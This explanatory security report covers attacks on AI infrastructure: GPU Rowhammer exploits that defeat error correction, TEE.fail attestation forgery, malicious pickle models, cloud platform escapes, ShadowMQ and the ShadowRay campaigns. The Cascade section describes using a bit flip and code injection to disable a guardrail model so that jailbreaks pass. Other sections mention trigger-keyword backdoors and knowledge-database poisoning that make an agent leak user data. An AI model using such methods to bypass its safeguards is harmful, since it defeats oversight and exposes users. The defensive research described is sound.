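GPU page tables are a better target than weights, and they sit in the same memory. In April 2026, three teams published similar attacks on them within two days. The attacker arranges for one of their own page tables to land on a weak bit, and hammers until an entry in it changes. If the altered entry points to another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit that table like ordinary data and give themselves access to any location in the GPU's memory. Each entry also has a field specifying whether the address is in the GPU's memory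 or the host's, and by changing it the attacker can reach the host's memory too.

*GPU Memory Exploits*, a page shared by the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, summarises two of these attacks. The GDDRHammer team tested 25 cards with GDDR6 memory and, by hammering the rows on both sides of the target, got about 64 times as many flips as earlier work. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked the page directory, one level above the page table, which let them swap a whole table for a forged one. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), GeForge produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and gave the attacker a root command line on the host.

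Both attacks reach the host only if its IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can read and write. Andrew Kwong, one of the GDDRHammer researchers, explains in *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026) that computers often ship with it disabled because it slows memory access a little and can cause compatibility problems.

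The third attack, *GPUBreach*, works even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU must still be able to write to the part of the host's memory where it exchanges messages with its driver. The Toronto team found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver used values from these messages without checking them. One value sets how many pieces of a message the driver copies into a buffer with room for 16. If the value is larger than 16, the driver overwrites the data after the buffer. The overflow let the team write to a kernel address of their choice and give their own process root rights. This ordinary driver bug was present in every version they tested, from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and does not depend on the GPU model.

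Lin and colleagues also demonstrated attacks confined to the GPU. They copied a language model's weights from a running inference server. They recovered secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library in 44 of 1,000 runs, although a key stayed in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. By changing a single instruction in a mathematics library that many models share, they reduced the accuracy of all five image classifiers to about 0.1%. Checking the classifiers' weights would not have revealed the change.

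### Getting past error correction

NVIDIA had advised worried customers to turn on error-correcting code memory (ECC), which stopped all of these attacks. On these cards, ECC seems to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one wrong bit or detect two, but not correct them. Three wrong bits can look like a single error in a different bit, so the circuit changes that bit too and reports the error as corrected. The early attacks produced so few flips that two in the same 16 bytes were very unlikely.

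*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more bit flips than earlier attacks, which spent most of their time on decoy rows to keep the chip's defence busy. GPUThor hammers the rows that cause flips much more often than the decoys. The GPU normally merges repeated requests for the same row, so the team spaced the requests to prevent this. They also found that the chip's defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, which leaves long gaps. With error correction off, they got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with about 550,000 for the best-known attack on CPU memory.

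The comparison below is for the one card that all five attacks have in common, the A6000. The flip counts are with ECC off.

| Attack | Published | Flips per GB | Furthest result | Conditions for that result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | ECC off |
| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | Control of the host | ECC off, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | Control of the host | ECC off |
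| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | Control of the host | ECC off, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | Control of the host | Works with ECC on |

With ECC on, the team found 94 double errors and one triple error in four banks of the A6000. The card did not detect the triple error, so the attack could continue as in GPUBreach and take over the host even with the IOMMU enabled. A double error makes the card shut down all its work, but only after about ten milliseconds. Until then, the attacker's program could still use the corrupted page table, and it needed less than one millisecond to become root. The double-error method requires the IOMMU to be off.

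Attackers can also easily use double errors to put a card out of action. The team caused about one an hour, and each one kills every job on the GPU until someone resets it. If a reset takes a cloud provider 20 minutes, the card is unavailable for more than a fifth of the day. After nine such errors in one bank, which took 18 hours, the card marked itself as defective and eligible for replacement.

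The A6000 is the only card on which the paper shows a takeover with error correction (ECC) enabled. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported this for all four cards, but the other three were in a cloud whose provider did not let the researchers turn ECC on. The A6000 attack also took four days of preparation on a machine with no other users, and the version that works with the IOMMU enabled relied on a single triple error in four banks. Other A6000s may have more such errors, or none.

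### Combining hardware and software attacks

An attacker may not need control of the whole host if flipping one bit can disable a safeguard. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) studies "compound" AI systems, which link several models with databases and tools. In its main example, a user's prompt passes through two safeguards. A query enhancer rewrites the prompt, which tends to break jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) because they often depend on exact wording. A guardrail model then labels the text safe or unsafe. The attack exploits a code injection flaw in the query enhancer's software to bypass the rewriting, and uses a Rowhammer bit flip to corrupt the guardrail's decision, so the jailbreak reaches the main model unaltered.

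A guardrail is a good target for bit flips because its whole output is one of two labels. Retraining it would not help, because the fault is in the memory. In the second example in *Cascade*, which needs no hardware fault, an attacker alters the system's knowledge database so that an agent sends a user's private data to a malicious application.

Banerjee and colleagues also built a tool that looks for such chains automatically. Given a description of the system and the attacker's goal and level of access, it searches several hundred known weaknesses in models, software and hardware. The tool is useful for finding combinations that separate security teams would miss, but less so for judging how likely an attack is, because each added step has its own conditions. The guardrail example requires both an unpatched software flaw and the ability to hammer the memory that holds the guardrail, and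 someone with that much access would often have a simpler way to do harm.

### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

As of April 2026, more than a decade after the first demonstrations, there were no known Rowhammer attacks in the wild, on GPUs or on anything else, according to *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs*. Some attacks may have gone undetected, since the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams think antivirus software is unlikely to catch theirs. But the better explanation is probably that criminals have easier options, such as stolen keys and unpatched servers. Intruders who get root on AI hosts have often used it for mundane purposes, such as tuning the processor to mine cryptocurrency faster.

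The attack now takes much less effort, though. With error correction off, taking over a machine that had an A6000 took 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's pattern and 1.1 minutes using GPUThor's. The researchers have published the code for GPUBreach and scheduled the release of GPUThor's code for 15 November 2026. An attacker still needs to run their own program on a vulnerable card, but a cloud customer can do that by renting one for an hour.

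GPUThor flipped bits on four GDDR6 workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, released from 2020 onward, but not on any of the newer cards or cards with HBM that were tested. The largest AI models mostly run on GPUs with HBM. These GPUs may still be vulnerable, because laboratory tests of bare HBM2 chips have produced flips after about 20,000 activations, and error correction inside the chips may be hiding some flips on finished cards.

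### Defences on the host

ECC is still worth turning on. It blocks all the attacks except GPUThor, and it raises GPUThor's preparation time on an A6000 from less than a minute to four days. That gives an administrator time to notice the surge of corrected errors that hammering causes, though the error count is an imperfect alarm because it largely stops rising after a few thousand. *GPUHammer*, by Lin and colleagues, reports that ECC slows machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%, and the check bytes take up about 6% of the memory. Customers notice those losses but not bit flips, which may be why the Toronto team found two cloud providers renting out such cards with ECC off by default.

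Protecting the host requires both the IOMMU and the driver. The IOMMU alone stops GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching the host, but GPUBreach gets through the memory that the driver shares with the GPU. The driver could block that route by checking every value it receives from the GPU. *GPUBreach* also recommends that the driver keep page tables well away from users' data, so that nobody can hammer the rows next to them. NVIDIA could make both changes in software. Neither would stop the bit flips, and OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, reports NVIDIA's warning that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. NVIDIA advises customers to combine ECC with an IOMMU, watch for memory errors and review how they share their GPUs.

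If a provider gives each tenant a whole GPU, an attacker has no neighbour on it whose data they could corrupt, but the provider loses a good deal of income if the GPU is idle half the time. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature is a cheaper compromise that splits one card into several instances, each with its own section of memory. Tenants then share no memory banks, so they should be unable to flip each other's bits. It is unknown whether this would stop an attack on page tables.

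Neither arrangement protects the host from the tenant, because GPUBreach works even when no other tenant shares the GPU. If the tenant's GPU is assigned to a separate virtual machine and the driver runs inside it, the tenant would take over only that machine. Companies that own their GPUs have a similar problem because, according to The Next Web, downloaded packages and AI agents also run code the companies have not vetted.

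Fully fixing the problem requires new hardware. Memory chips could count the activations of every row and refresh neighbouring rows before any bits flip, or use a stronger error-correcting code that corrects several errors at once. The stronger code would take up more memory and reduce speed more than ECC does now.

### Confidential computing and attestation

All these defences assume that the people who run the host are honest and competent. A customer who rents a GPU to run a valuable model might prefer not to rely on that, and confidential computing is meant to remove the need. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so even an administrator with root on the host sees only scrambled data. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). According to *TEE.fail*, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA build these features into their server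 hardware.

The customer needs some way to tell a protected machine from one that merely claims to be protected. Attestation provides it, in roughly these steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each processor and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a report containing this number, the fingerprint and its security settings.
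4. The customer verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and checks that the fingerprint is the expected one. The random number shows that the report is not an old recording.
5. If everything matches, the customer sends the key that decrypts the model weights.

A GPU with confidential computing can produce a similar report about itself. The procedure depends on nobody being able to extract the signing key from the processor.

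In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University recovered signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems with TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server. They placed a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory and recorded the traffic (SecurityWeek). The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The traffic was encrypted, but the same data written to the same memory location always produced the same encrypted text. An attacker can therefore build a dictionary that translates encrypted text back into plain text when the data has few possible values (Intel, 2025). The researchers used this approach to recover the keys.

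An attacker with a stolen key can sign a report for a machine that has no protection. The customer's checks succeed, and the customer sends the weights to a computer where the attacker can read them. The researchers showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing, even though they did not break into the GPU, because NVIDIA's guarantees depend in part on the processor beside the GPU.

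AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because its technology is not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position. That is reasonable for customers worried about other tenants or remote intruders with root, who cannot attach a device to the memory. It is less satisfactory for customers who chose confidential computing because they did not trust the provider. The provider's staff can open the server, so these customers still depend on the data centre's locks, cameras and background checks.

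## Inference engines: model files and messages that run code

An inference server must load a model file before it can answer requests. Many model files use pickle, a Python data format that can run commands on the machine that opens the file. Several inference engines also use pickle for messages between their processes, so an attacker who can reach the right network port may be able to run commands without getting a model file loaded.

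### How loading a file can run code

A running program keeps its data in memory as objects, such as lists, tables and grids of numbers. Serialisation turns these objects into a sequence of bytes that the program can save or send, and deserialisation rebuilds the objects from those bytes.

Some file formats, such as JSON, store only data like numbers, text and lists, and the program that reads the file controls how they are used. Pickle is more flexible. It can save almost any Python object, including objects of types that programmers define themselves, because it stores instructions for rebuilding each object along with the data. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains that Python carries out those instructions as it loads the file.

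An instruction can name a Python function and supply its arguments. Legitimate model files use this to call a function that assembles raw numbers into a block of weights, but a malicious file can name a function that runs an operating-system command. Python then calls that function with all the rights of the program loading the file. The attacker can leave the real weights in place, so the model still works normally and the victim notices nothing.

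Pickle became common in AI because PyTorch uses it to save models. Smith and Ingram report that people found more than 100 malicious models that used this trick in early 2024 on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, and were still finding them a year later. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes more PyTorch files on the site that run system commands when loaded.

### Uploaded models on shared platforms

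A malicious model is most dangerous on a platform that loads models for anyone. In 2024 Wiz published research on three such platforms: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. Its researchers started as ordinary customers, ran their own code on each provider's machines and looked for a way to reach other customers' data.

Hugging Face's Inference API lets people try a model without installing it. Wiz copied GPT-2, an old open language model, altered it to open a remote command line when loaded, and uploaded it. A later version answered ordinary questions correctly but ran a command whenever the prompt contained a secret keyword. Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels the dangerous ones, but at the time it still ran those models.

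The model ran in a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. Kubernetes is software that runs containers in small groups, called pods, across many machines, called nodes. From the model's pod, Wiz's researchers could query the node's metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine gets its own credentials. They used those credentials to act as the node, list the cluster's pods and read secrets that could have given them further access to the system. Amazon's default settings allowed this, and Wiz recommends changing them so that pods cannot reach the metadata service.

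Wiz found a second weakness, this one in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting AI applications. Finished applications ran under tight restrictions, but code that ran while the platform was building an application's container image could reach an internal image registry shared by many customers. Wiz could have overwritten any image in it. Hugging Face reports that it has resolved all the issues and now more strictly separates the areas where models run. It considered banning pickle but kept supporting it, with scans and warnings, because so many users still depended on it.

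Replicate accepts models as container images, so Wiz could run code there without using pickle. *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that Wiz's researchers had root inside their container but could not easily escape from it. However, their container shared a network namespace, and hence its network connections, with a second container that passed instructions to the model. The second container had an unencrypted connection to a Redis database that queued requests from many customers. The researchers did not have the database's password, so they inserted their own commands into this connection, which was already logged in. In a test on another of their own accounts, they diverted a request to a server they controlled, read the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer.

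Replicate already knew this traffic was unencrypted. Three of its staff, who post as nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, explain in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* that the company thought the isolation between containers gave it time to fix this, but had overlooked the shared network. On 2 February 2024, within a day of Wiz's advice, Replicate removed the privileges that let model containers read and inject raw network traffic. By 20 February it was also encrypting all internal traffic from the model pods. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

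Many customers' prompts still passed through the same queue. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025), a set of slides for the Black Hat security conference, describes how Wiz later got back into Replicate through an escape in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. The researchers searched the host's files and reached the Redis queue again.

SAP AI Core lets companies train and run models, so it runs customers' code by design. According to Wiz's *SAPwned*, a program called Istio restricted what the researchers' training job could reach on the network. SAP stopped customers from running jobs as root, but let them choose any other user number. The network rules exempted traffic from Istio's own user number, 1337, so the restrictions no longer applied when the researchers ran their job under that number.

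Several services on the internal network required no login. Six file shares contained customers' code and training data, sorted by customer number. A server called Tiller, which installed software on the cluster, accepted a package from Wiz that gave the researchers full administrator rights. They could then read credentials that customers had stored for SAP's service. They confirmed this by reading their own account's keys to Amazon's cloud, SAP's HANA database and Docker Hub.

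Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024. SAP made a first fix and replaced the exposed secrets on 16 February, but Wiz bypassed the fix within two weeks using two new flaws. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May. Wiz judged that the attack would have been a minor incident if the internal services had checked who was calling them.

### ShadowMQ: one mistake in several engines

A large model may need several GPUs or machines, so an inference engine often consists of many processes that send one another messages. Several engines use the ZeroMQ messaging library, whose Python version includes a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and unpickles it. If an engine uses this function to receive messages on a port open to the network and does not check who is sending them, anyone who can reach the port can send a pickle that runs a command.

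Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces how this mistake spread. Oligo found it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in other engines, whose developers had copied files from one project to another. SGLang's vulnerable file opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The table shows the situation in November 2025, when Oligo published its findings.

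| Engine | Flaw | Dated by Oligo | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | JSON in place of pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | A safe new engine became the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Senders must prove they hold a secret key |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | msgpack, a data format, in place of pickle |
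| SGLang | None listed | – | Incomplete |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None listed | – | None |

The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. The danger depends mostly on whether strangers can reach the ZeroMQ port. Oligo found thousands of these ports exposed to the internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers. But many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so this is not a count of vulnerable AI servers.

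In March 2026, CERT/CC disclosed two more flaws of the same kind in SGLang, one in the part that generates images and other media and one in the part that spreads the encoding of inputs over several machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the first at 9.8 and lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as affected. Each flaw could be exploited only if the operator had turned on the affected feature, and version 0.5.10 fixed both. Another flaw of this kind appeared in July, in a backup system for models split across machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) scores it at 9.1.

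Two weeks later, CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws. One let attackers bypass a check of incoming pickles against a list of forbidden functions, because the list was incomplete. Another let an attacker copy the server's full model weights without executing code. If the operator had set no API keys, the attacker could tell the server to broadcast the weights, using a function meant for sharing them with other machines. As of 30 July, none of the six flaws had a patch, and CERT/CC had been unable to coordinate with the maintainers. The maintainers had started to replace pickle with msgpack, but pickle was still the default.

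### Attacks that need no pickle

Some models come with their own Python code, because a new design may need steps that the inference engine doesn't yet have. vLLM's `trust_remote_code` setting lets the operator refuse to run such code. In CVE-2026-22807, vLLM loaded a model's code without checking the setting. Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* explains that the code ran as the server started, so the attacker did not need to send a request.

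In a related flaw, CVE-2026-27893, two of vLLM's files for particular models always allowed a model's code to run, even if the operator had explicitly refused. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2297* (2026), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 and lists versions from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.18.0 as affected. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* notes that vLLM had already fixed two similar problems in other parts of its code. Developers have to check the operator's choice everywhere the program can load a model's code.

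Even a short piece of text in a model file can run an attacker's code. GGUF, a format often used for running models on ordinary computers, can include a chat template, which arranges a conversation in the form that the model expects. SGLang processed these templates with a tool that can also run Python, and its developers had not restricted the tool to prevent this. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack in which the victim loads a malicious GGUF file, and the hidden code runs when a request reaches the function that ranks documents by relevance. The flaw, CVE-2026-5760, has a severity score of 9.8 and affects SGLang versions before 0.5.11, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*.

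A chain of three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) could also be exploited without a malicious model. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes the attack, which began with a small information leak in the part of Triton that runs Python models. An oversized request triggered an error message containing the name of a private area of memory that Triton's processes used to communicate. Triton also lets clients name an area of shared memory for large inputs, and it did not check whether that area was one of its private ones. An attacker could submit the leaked name, read and write the private area, and use that access to take over the server.

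SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models* points out that the attacker needed no login. Wiz reported the vulnerability chain in May 2025, and TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* gives 25.07 as the first safe version of Triton.

### A survey of nearly a million hosted applications

To find out how common such problems are, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, looked for them in 972,546 public AI applications, which wrap a model in a web page or an API. Of these, 938,602 were on Hugging Face, 25,340 on Replicate and 8,604 on the Chinese platform ModelScope. The researchers collected source code, container images and descriptive data between September 2024 and December 2025.

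Their tool, Insightor, traces data through a program's code. If text from a user can reach a function that runs system commands, for example, the tool flags a possible injection flaw. If a stored secret can reach a function that writes to the log, it flags a possible leak. Others could see a logged secret because Hugging Face let any user read the logs of any public application, although its website hid the button for doing so. The researchers then checked random samples of the flagged cases by hand.

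| What they looked for | Flagged | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input that can run commands | 1,442 | 300 | 83 |
| Secrets written to logs | 936 | 500 | 94 |

The samples suggest about 400 real injection flaws and 175 real leaks, so the flagged totals are several times too high. The researchers also checked 100 high-risk applications that the tool had not flagged and found three injection flaws and two leaks.

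Outdated software was far more common than either of these flaws. Gu and colleagues found that 139,475 applications (14.34%) used a version of Gradio, a popular kit for building AI web pages, with at least one known flaw that could let attackers run code. They checked only version numbers, and many of these applications may not be exploitable in practice, so the figure is better evidence of slow patching than of how many applications attackers could exploit.

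They also found 43 applications with cryptocurrency-mining code and 27 with signs of a backdoor, some of them more than a year old. One user had duplicated a backdoored application, publishing a second copy of the backdoor. The hidden commands show that someone was prepared to attack an application's users, but not that anyone fell victim. The platforms had removed eight of the 27 by the time the researchers wrote.

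Gu and colleagues tested the three platforms for several known Kubernetes mistakes, including poor network isolation, and found none that let one application reach another. This offers some reassurance about the weaknesses that Wiz had exploited. But within a single application, different users' requests could share a container and its temporary files, so an attacker who broke into a popular application could wait for the next user's data.

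### An old flaw with a new source of files

Attackers were using unsafe deserialisation against Java and PHP websites long before the AI boom, and the standard catalogue of software weaknesses lists it as CWE-502. After gaining initial access to the three platforms, Wiz also relied on ordinary cloud mistakes, such as internal services without passwords and a metadata service open to every container. A good cloud security team would look for all of these whether or not the customers were running AI.

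Organisations load files from strangers more often when they work with AI. A company would normally hesitate to run an unknown author's program on its most expensive servers. But a model file may be tens of gigabytes in size and looks like data, so engineers download and test one after another. Wiz argues that models "in practice are actually code". That is literally true of pickle files, and it is a sensible assumption about any download that includes scripts or templates.

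Developers of inference engines used pickled messages because they wanted speed and assumed that only their own processes would use the internal network. Developers of many other kinds of distributed software have made the same assumption. The assumption fails when an operator accidentally exposes a port or an intruder gets into any machine on the network. The second case is easy to overlook because a scan from the internet would find nothing wrong.

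### Loading models more safely

Safetensors, a format that Nicolas Patry of Hugging Face developed, prevents weights files from running code when they are loaded. The file begins with a plain list giving the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is raw numbers. The format has no way to name a function, so the loader has nothing to call. Hugging Face reports that the security firm Trail of Bits has audited the format. If a model is available both as safetensors and in another format, the safetensors copy is preferable.

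Safetensors protects only the weights, however, and a model in that format can still come with Python code. Older pickle models also need converting, and the converter has to open the unsafe file first, so conversion should run on an isolated machine that holds nothing worth stealing. Gu and colleagues mention a flaw in an official Hugging Face conversion application that let attackers impersonate its bot.

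Scanners such as Picklescan, which Hugging Face and Microsoft built together, search a pickle file for functions that a model has no reason to call. They catch careless attackers, but a more careful one can use a dangerous function that is missing from the scanner's list, or package the file so that the loader can read it but the scanner can't. SGLang's list of forbidden functions failed because it left out dangerous ones. A list of permitted functions is safer, because loading weights requires only a few. PyTorch offers a restricted mode that works this way, but SGLang could fall back to the unrestricted mode when loading a model from Hugging Face, which was one of its July flaws.

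Old file versions can defeat a safe mode too. The AI library Keras blocks code in custom layers of a model, but Smith and Ingram explain that, for compatibility, it still loads files from version 2.12 or earlier by the old, unsafe method. An attacker only has to supply a file in the old format to get around the block.

Signing a model lets the recipient check who published it and that nobody has altered it since. This helps against a tampered copy or an impostor's upload if the recipient knows which publisher to expect. It does not protect against a publisher who is malicious or whose account an attacker has taken over.

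A signed model file in a safe format can still have a backdoor in its weights that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, concludes that completely removing such a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Statistical checks of the weights are also much less effective on large models than on small ones.

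For messages inside a cluster, Oligo recommends authentication with either TLS, the encryption used by secure websites, or an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a shared secret key. The receiver must verify the HMAC before unpickling anything. NVIDIA chose an HMAC for TensorRT-LLM, which blocks messages from anyone without the key and requires little change to the engine. But an intruder who takes over one machine gets the key and can then send valid pickles to the others. Replacing pickle with JSON or msgpack also protects against that intruder, but requires rewriting every message that relied on pickle's flexibility. A quicker interim measure is to bind these ports to a private network interface and block everything else.

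Hosts that must load untrusted models, whatever the format, should assume that the models will run code. The process that loads a model should have no cloud credentials, no access to the metadata service and no route to internal systems. If the models come from strangers, each customer's models should run in a separate microVM. Outgoing connections need limits too. Gu and colleagues found that all three platforms let applications contact any address on the standard web ports, which a malicious application could use to send users' data to an outside server. Blocking those connections would break many legitimate applications that call outside services, so a platform would need a list of permitted destinations for each application. Even a well-isolated model still receives users' prompts and determines the answers they get.

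## Inference APIs: open endpoints and stolen computing

Hundreds of thousands of AI services are reachable from the internet, and many accept requests without authentication. An attacker can use an open inference server without a malicious model file or a software flaw. Strangers use these services to run models at the owner's expense, and on some they can run any command.

### Why servers answer strangers

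A program that accepts network connections listens on an address. If it listens on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, only programs on the same computer can connect. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections through all the computer's network interfaces, including any that face the internet.

Ollama listens on loopback by default, which is safe for one person with a laptop. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) points out that Ollama's documented setting for several users is `OLLAMA_HOST=0.0.0.0`. Ollama has no login of its own, so a team that uses this setting to share a server can easily open its models to anyone who can reach port 11434. Containers can cause the same accident less visibly, because the container software may forward outside connections to a service that the developer thinks is local.

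Ray is an open-source framework, developed by Anyscale, that spreads work over a cluster of machines. Companies use it to train and serve models too large for one machine. Ray runs any Python program or shell command that a user submits as a job. The interface for submitting jobs shares a port with Ray's web dashboard and was designed without a login. Ray's documentation tells operators to provide security outside the cluster, for example with a firewall. But Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild* reports that Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged people to open the dashboard on 0.0.0.0, and that many ready-made templates did the same.

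### The dispute over Ray

In late 2023 the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five problems in Ray. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, the missing login, is CVE-2023-48022 and has a severity score of 9.8.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) calls the reports bugs rather than vulnerabilities. The company argues that Ray exists to run its users' code, so strangers can misuse it only if an operator puts it on a network they can reach. According to Oligo, Anyscale accepted that Ray should eventually have a login but postponed adding one because the change was complex and could break existing systems.

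Oligo objects that many operators never read the warning. The public record of the flaw also carries the label "disputed", and many security scanners skip disputed entries. A company could therefore install the newest version of Ray, get a clean scan and still be open to anyone.

Ray 2.52.0 added an optional token login but left it off by default. That default briefly had its own vulnerability number. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the issuer withdrew the number because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model, and because the new entry conflicted with the earlier one. The original flaw was still marked as disputed in October 2026, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023).

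Anyscale is right that Ray would be useless if a patch stopped it from running code. But that is a poor reason to leave the login off, since authorised users could still run code after logging in. A firewall is also a single barrier, and one wrong rule removes it.

### ShadowRay

Attackers exploited the flaw while the dispute continued. In March 2024 Oligo reported finding hundreds of compromised Ray clusters and named the campaign ShadowRay. The oldest sign of an intruder was a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that gives an attacker a command line. It dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the flaw became public. MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected.

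Most of the clusters that Oligo found had cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells on them. The job history, which anyone could read in the dashboard, showed that intruders had copied password hashes. They could also access production database passwords, SSH keys and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack.

Oligo estimated that the machines involved might be worth almost a billion dollars. It based this figure on the price of renting such machines, so the figure does not measure what the victims lost. The number of victims is also uncertain. Oligo wrote of thousands of exposed servers, but Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted only 315 affected hosts that month in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). One exposed host can give access to a cluster of many machines, which may explain part of the difference.

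A different group ran the second campaign, which Oligo's researchers found in November 2025 and which may have started in September 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe how it spread:

1. The attackers sent many Ray servers a small job that contacted an address they were watching. Any server that made contact had run the job, so it was open.
2. They sent the open servers a second job, which counted the processors and GPUs and claimed about 60% of them, leaving enough for the owner's work to continue.
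3. They used Ray's own scheduler to run their software on every machine in the cluster.
4. Every 15 minutes, each machine downloaded the latest version of the attackers' script from the code-hosting site GitLab.
5. The compromised clusters searched for more open Ray servers and attacked them in the same way.

The miners had names like those of ordinary system processes, and the attackers' scripts shut down rival groups' miners. Explanatory comments in the code suggest that a language model wrote parts of it. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

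One victim's cluster had more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent on demand. Another server gave access to a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. By then Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, although some were honeypots. The summary of a June 2026 conference talk listed by OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, describes the campaign as still active and growing.

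### How many model services are open?

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) made the broadest published count of AI services on the internet in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. They used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for the characteristic ports, page titles and response headers of 15 AI frameworks, and had found 320,102 services by 20 April 2025.

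The researchers tested how many services would respond to requests without a login. They collected 158 API functions from the frameworks' documentation and called them on a random sample of each framework's services, large enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The table shows some of the results.

| Framework | What it does | Services found | Sample that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
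| Ollama | Serves models | 155,423 | 309 of 384 (80.47%) |
| Open WebUI | Chat page for models | 37,242 | 2 of 381 (0.52%) |
| Jan | Chat application | 28,445 | 5 of 380 (1.32%) |
| Jupyter Notebook | Runs code in a web page | 24,531 | 53 of 379 (13.98%) |
| ComfyUI | Generates images | 15,219 | 42 of 375 (11.20%) |
| Gradio | Builds web pages for models | 9,729 | 60 of 370 (16.22%) |
| vLLM | Serves models | 6,077 | 10 of 362 (2.76%) |

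Hou and colleagues give no overall share, but multiplying each framework's rate by its number of services suggests that about 133,000 would have answered, or roughly 43% of those in the 13 frameworks they could test. Most of these, about 125,000, were Ollama servers. Services that did not answer were not necessarily secure, since some may have been broken or used different addresses for their functions.

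In the Ollama sample, 75% of servers listed their models, 57% responded to requests to generate text and 28% responded to requests to the function that deletes a model. The researchers sent only harmless requests, so they did not test whether a stranger could delete anything. Across all 15 frameworks, 129,811 services (just over 40%) used unencrypted HTTP. Anyone on the network between the user and such a server can read the prompts and change the answers.

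The total probably overstates the number of separate systems, because 6,206 of the services shared one web domain and two internet addresses. It also misses most exposed Ray systems, because the researchers searched only for Ray Serve, a component that serves models, and found 365 services. Oligo counted exposed Ray dashboards, which use a different port.

### What honeypots recorded

A survey counts open servers but cannot show who uses them. Honeypots can, but an AI honeypot is awkward to build because attackers can use a real model for free, perhaps against someone else, and may notice if the honeypot runs no model.

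Hammouchi and Lenzini, of the University of Luxembourg, built InferD, a decoy that imitates 14 services, including Ollama, vLLM and the APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic, without running any of them. It takes every answer from a set of prepared replies, with 40 to 60 versions of a typical model response, and varies details such as the token count. It records any command an attacker submits but never executes it. A kernel rule also prevents the decoy from opening connections to the outside.

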